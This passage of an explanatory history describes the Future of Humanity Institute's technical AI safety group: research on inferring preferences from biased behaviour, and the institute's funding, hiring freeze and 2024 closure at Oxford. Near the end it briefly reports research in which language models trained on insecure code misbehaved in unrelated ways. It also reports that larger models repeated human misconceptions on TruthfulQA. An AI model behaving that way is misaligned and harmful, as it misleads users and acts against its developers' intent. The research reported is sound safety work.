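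Evans and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. A Naive agent does not foresee that it will change its mind, so it takes the shortest route to the café, passes the doughnut shop on the way, and stops for a doughnut. A Sophisticated agent foresees this and may take a longer route to avoid temptation.

Their program considers a large set of candidate agents. Each candidate combines a set of desires, a set of beliefs (about which restaurants are open, for example), a degree of randomness in its choices, and a type: Naive, Sophisticated or free of discounting. If it discounts, it also has a discount rate. For each candidate, the program calculates how likely the observed steps would be. It then weighs the candidates by Bayes' rule:

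P(candidate | steps) ∝ P(steps | candidate) × P(candidate)

The program therefore infers desires, beliefs and biases together, and its conclusion about one can depend on its conclusion about another.

### Cafés, doughnuts and fifty judges

Evans and colleagues tested the program on small grid maps with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. In one episode, the agent heads for the café but ends up at the farther doughnut branch. Anyone who had wanted a doughnut from the start would have gone to the nearer branch, so the program infers that the agent is either very erratic or Naive. If it is Naive, it must value the café slightly more than the doughnuts, because with a stronger preference it would have kept walking to the café.

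In another episode, the agent takes a long route to the café. It may have been avoiding the doughnuts. If the noodle shop on the way is closed, the agent may instead have set out for noodles without knowing the shop was closed. The program rules out neither explanation.

They then asked people to judge the same episodes. Kumar reports that they recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and treated their judgments as a "gold standard" because preference-learning algorithms were still primitive. The 120 people in the first experiment had seen the agent choose the café before and knew that it had accurate information. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

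In the second, 31 people explained one route and 40 explained the other, without that background. They more often suggested that the agent did not know about the nearer branch or simply preferred the farther one. Of the four kinds of explanation, the program and the people agreed on which was the least plausible for each route.

In the last experiment, which is the most direct test, fifty people watched an agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the people agreed. The paper calls them a majority, but 54 per cent of fifty is 27 people, which could easily be an even split. Its stated margin of 7 points also looks too small, since the usual 95 per cent margin for fifty yes-or-no answers is about 14. Still, about half the judges did not simply count the choices. This is a problem for the standard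 approach, which infers a preference for doughnuts from the same three walks.

The test compares the program only with the judges, so it doesn't show that either was right about what the agent wanted. Evans and his co-authors acknowledged this, and named better standards of comparison and more realistic scenarios as the next priorities. The program also scaled poorly because it checked every candidate on a grid of possible settings. Five quantities with ten settings each already make 100,000 candidates. A follow-up paper, which Kumar summarises, added procrastinators and short-sighted planners. It showed that an algorithm can make arbitrarily bad mistakes if it wrongly assumes the agent is optimal.

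### Can behaviour separate a preference from a bias?

Evans's program could distinguish a person's temptations from their preferences because its designers had given it a short list of possible biases. Two FHI researchers, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), soon showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* how much such inferences depend on assumptions about bias. They divide a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns rewards into actions and includes the person's biases. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, a woman who eats doughnuts may love them and plan well, hate them and plan so badly that she always does what she likes least, or want nothing and act by reflex.

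Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the last two stories are at most slightly more complicated than the sensible one, if complexity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes a story. Turning the sensible story into the perverse one takes little more than two minus signs, one on the rewards and one on the planner. The story in which she wants nothing is simpler than the sensible one. This argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, a term with no settled definition. More observation would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows her behaviour perfectly.

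The observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a judgment about what counts as a mistake that observation alone cannot supply. People constantly make such judgments about each other and often agree, which is presumably why Evans could use strangers on the internet as a standard. Inferring preferences is still possible despite the theorem, but someone has to choose the assumptions, and a bad choice does not necessarily lead to bad predictions.

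Even assuming the right bias may not be enough to learn what someone wants. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a hyperbolic discounter for whom buying a gym membership is worth −1, exercising −16 and the benefits afterwards 30. At home, the whole plan looks worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so a Naive agent buys the membership. At the gym, exercising looks worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent goes home without exercising.

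Suppose a second Naive agent enjoys owning a membership (1), mildly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no benefit from it (0). It also values buying at 1 and exercising at −1, so the two agents behave identically in this situation, including how often they slip. But only the first would gain from a push to exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every environment of the type they study, even with unlimited data.

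Researchers are still working on the problem much as Evans posed it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) still describes the standard assumption of inverse reinforcement learning as optimal choice with some noise. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues consider people who are discovering what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film.

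If an observer knows only that this person's choices become nearly as good, on average, as always picking the best kind, the observer can learn which kind is best by copying the latest choice. But no algorithm can guarantee to learn how much better that kind is than the others. To learn how strong the preferences are, Abdel Sadek and colleagues need a more specific model, in which the person's choices are random in a known way and the person's estimates of what they like converge on the truth.

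No such model of behaviour will be exactly right about a real person. Skalse's *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* therefore examines how far a small error in the model can distort the inferred preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning is attractive because records of what people do are far more plentiful than the ratings that other methods rely on. But if small errors cause large distortions, Skalse thinks researchers should probably give up on the method.

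## The group's place in the Faculty of Philosophy

By 2016 FHI's technical researchers were publishing at machine learning conferences and meeting DeepMind staff every week, but they still worked for a philosophy faculty. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes FHI as part of the Faculty of Philosophy and an associate of the Oxford Martin School. The school funded FHI until 2015 and provided research contacts afterwards, while the faculty ran FHI's hiring and accounts.

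### Employer, panel and paymaster

The University of Oxford employed FHI's researchers. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Senior Research Scholar*, a job description from about 2019, lists the department as the Faculty of Philosophy and the division as Humanities. The post paid between £32,236 and £36,609 a year and lasted 24 months, with a possible extension if there was funding.

The Future of Humanity Institute hired technical staff in the same way. *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!* (Conn, 2015) directed applicants for a post on the control problem at SAIRC to Oxford's central recruitment website. When the institute advertised another technical AI safety fellowship in 2018, it gave a philosophy faculty address for questions.

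Appointment panels included faculty members from outside FHI, and Sandberg recalls that some early recruits had to produce work that these outsiders could understand. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) describes his own interview in 2005, when he explained some neuroscience to the faculty's staff in a faculty room named after the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Such a panel could follow a philosophical argument about superintelligence but would have had more trouble telling a good paper on reinforcement learning from a mediocre one.

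Grants also passed through the faculty. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, FHI's administrators had to read and write 308 emails before the money reached FHI's account within the faculty. One administrator proposed "the Oxford" as a unit of measurement equal to this amount of work.

### What Oxford gave the group

FHI's staff valued Oxford's name, and their attachment to it held them back when they considered leaving the university in the institute's last years. In a 2018 poem about FHI, Bostrom joked that at Oxford "our unusual proclivities are shielded from ridicule". The name probably helped the technical researchers most early on, when few people in AI took their subject seriously.

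FHI's researchers also had time, because they had no duty to teach and the pressure to publish in the usual academic places eased over the years. Armstrong could return repeatedly to the problem of the off switch between 2010 and 2016, although it had hardly any audience for much of that period.

It is harder to credit the faculty with the group's contact with philosophers. FHI shared its first offices with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, another Oxford research centre, and the two stayed close until FHI moved in 2021. But Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty, and an academic from another department told Ough that the faculty's philosophers seemed to have little regard for FHI. The philosophers Armstrong and Evans saw every day were mostly their colleagues at the institute.

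### What it cost

Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to arrange a senior appointment for anyone whose home discipline belonged to another faculty. This mattered more to the technical group than to FHI's philosophers, because the group lacked a senior machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) includes the complaint that junior researchers at FHI worked without much attention from anyone resembling a principal investigator (the senior scientist who runs a laboratory). Open Philanthropy's staff thought that more guidance might help the researchers choose better projects. Bostrom chose to give little guidance, and he was not a machine learning researcher.

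Sandberg also complains that FHI could only hire people with a conventional academic background, by which he means postdoctoral researchers from elite universities. This seems too strong. The 2018 technical fellowship asked for a bachelor's or master's degree and some experience of contributing to publications, and FHI offered to train people who were new to AI safety. However, a hiring panel may still prefer candidates with doctorates even when the advertisement doesn't require one.

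The short contracts were partly FHI's own policy. Sandberg says that dismissing anyone at Oxford was basically impossible, so FHI took chances on unusual people by offering them two or three years at a time. Perhaps 30 per cent received an extension. This suits an institute looking for rare talent, but it's a poor offer to a machine learning researcher with other options, especially when the salary has to fit the university's pay scale.

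In spring 2018 FHI counted three researchers in technical AI safety, apart from Bostrom. The group trained many more people than it kept. Evans lists twelve people he mentored between 2016 and 2018, several of whom now work at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other AI organisations.

### Computer science next door

Oxford had machine learning researchers in other departments. In its 2018 advertisement, FHI mentioned research collaborations with the university's Machine Learning Group, DeepMind and Stanford. Evans wrote a 2019 paper with Yarin Gal, an Oxford computer scientist, on whether reinforcement learning agents trained in a few environments behave safely in new ones.

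These were working relationships between researchers. There is no sign that anyone in the group held a joint post in computer science or engineering, or that either department shared responsibility for the group.

The closest thing to a formal link was a doctoral scholarship scheme that FHI started in 2018. According to FHI's *Open Positions at FHI*, applicants had to apply first to an Oxford doctoral programme and then to FHI for funding. A student could thus belong to the computer science department and be funded by FHI. Sandberg mentions scholarship holders in computer science, engineering, law and zoology.

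The group could probably have recruited senior machine learning staff more easily inside one of those departments. But it is doubtful that a computer science department would have hired Armstrong in 2011 to work on controlling machines that did not exist. The philosophy faculty was a reasonable place to begin such work, though expanding it there was awkward.

### More money than the faculty could spend

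In 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £1.62 million, which made expansion possible. At the time, FHI took in about £1 million a year, mostly from academic grants that arrived irregularly, and spent about the same amount. It planned to put £1 million of the new money into its unrestricted reserves, raising them from £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to spend the rest on junior staff. With enough in reserve to cover a year's costs, FHI could offer someone a job before it knew the result of a grant application, or keep a researcher on between grants.

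The following year, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, an associated foundation, promised a much larger sum of up to £13.3 million, with £6 million firmly committed at the start. The Oxford Martin School reported that it was the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy.

Little of Open Philanthropy's 2018 award seems to have gone directly to the technical group. The largest items on the funder's page about the award, *Future of Humanity Institute*, are a training programme for young researchers, biosecurity and AI governance, although the school named technical AI safety first among the fields that would benefit.

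The training programme helped the group indirectly. Stephanie Lin, one of its research scholars, worked with Evans on TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common human misconceptions. The larger models they tested did worse, presumably because they had learned to imitate people more closely, including their errors.

A large part of the 2018 money was never spent. Some of it depended on successful hiring, and by January 2021 Open Philanthropy had committed $12.25 million (about £9.4 million at $1.30 to the pound), or 70 per cent of the maximum. Sandberg blames the faculty, which had too few administrators to handle the hiring and later stopped it.

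By then FHI had grown from 24 staff in 2016 to around 40. Ough writes that it had become larger than the faculty that housed it. If he means the number of academics, this can't be right, because the faculty had more than 150, about 60 of them in permanent posts. But FHI employed many people who weren't philosophers, often on short contracts funded by donations, so it must have created an unusually large amount of work for the faculty's administrators.

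### The freeze

In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that every former staff member who spoke to Ough believed the measures were meant to throttle the institute. Sandberg gives a similar account and says that FHI eventually lost its lead researchers and many of its junior ones because of the freeze.

FHI negotiated occasional exceptions to the hiring ban, and in 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.1 million for early-career researchers, to be paid through the university. It also recommended $400,000 for FHI's administration through Effective Ventures, a charity outside Oxford, which suggests that donors had begun looking for ways to bypass the faculty.

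Even a partial hiring ban was serious for a group of about three people on fixed terms, since anyone who left might not be replaced. The governance researchers, FHI's largest team, left the university in 2021 and set up independently. By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size.

Ough gives one example of what FHI could not do under these arrangements. It comes from outside AI, but it involved hiring software engineers, whom machine learning research often needs too. Jan Kulveit, who had led a project forecasting the spread of COVID-19, wanted to extend it to the whole world and had been offered a grant. He needed to hire outside engineers, and the university found the grant too difficult to accept.

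### Whose fault was it?

Most of this account comes from people who worked at FHI, some of whom blame the institute. Sandberg admits that FHI did not put enough effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty. He also says it repeatedly misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages, and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Some of the offences were trivial. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email and travelled without filing risk assessments. They once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, and the faculty ended up paying the bill.

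FHI's management also had internal critics. Cotton-Barratt, who ran the training programme, resigned in August 2021, criticising Bostrom in his letter for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought it was well meant but said it set FHI back administratively by about a year. FHI had also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which staff said annoyed the university.

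The faculty and FHI disagreed more deeply about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued much-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. The technical group fitted neither description neatly. It published peer-reviewed papers, but mostly at computer science conferences, which would have done little for a philosophy faculty's standing.

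In late 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency company collapsed in a fraud. This damaged the reputation of the effective altruism movement, which he had funded and which had close ties to FHI. In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a 1996 email in which he had made racist claims about intelligence. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere, and he returned to work.

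The freeze began about two years before the first scandal, so the scandals could not have caused it. They may have made FHI harder to defend in late 2023, when the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

### The closure

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher there, had learned of the closure in March from a university IT worker who came to ask for his computer back. In its parting statement, the institute recorded the freeze and the decision on contracts. It also noted that AI companies and government agencies now study questions that had once barely survived "at the margins of a single philosophy department".

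In a short statement, the university said that it regularly considers the best structures for its research, that it decided to close FHI after doing so, and that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue the work. It gave no reason for the decision. Bostrom told Ough that the university had cited a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute, and had said no when he asked whether the email had contributed to the decision. Oxford has not disputed this.

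A shortage of administrators is believable, given how much of the 2018 grant went unspent, but it explains the 2024 closure less well, because FHI was by then far smaller than at its peak. Some people outside the institute objected to its ideas. The student newspaper Cherwell headlined its report *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, but a critic's accusation is not evidence of the university's motive. One former member of staff speculated that the faculty might have been jealous of FHI's money and fame.

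The faculty does not seem to have objected to FHI's subject matter. Within four months of FHI's closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with entirely new staff. The Global Priorities Institute, which worked on related questions in a more conventional academic style, was still part of the faculty in November 2024. The most likely explanation for the closure is that the faculty lost patience with FHI over several years, for reasons to which both sides contributed. Toby Ord, a philosopher who had worked at FHI since its early years, told colleagues at a farewell gathering that its closure had been "overdetermined". Bostrom said he wished he had closed it himself in 2019 or 2020.

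### Where the early researchers went

Leike went on from DeepMind to lead alignment research at OpenAI and then joined Anthropic, where he still worked in autumn 2025, according to Evans's website. Evans now directs Truthful AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, and is affiliated with an AI safety centre at the university there. In autumn 2025 he was recruiting researchers for January 2026. His recent work includes experiments in which training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, made it misbehave in unrelated ways.

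Armstrong co-founded a start-up that is trying to build fundamentally safe AI, and in 2025 he was its chief mathematician. Dewey does not appear in Ough's account of where FHI's staff went, and it is unclear where he works in 2026.
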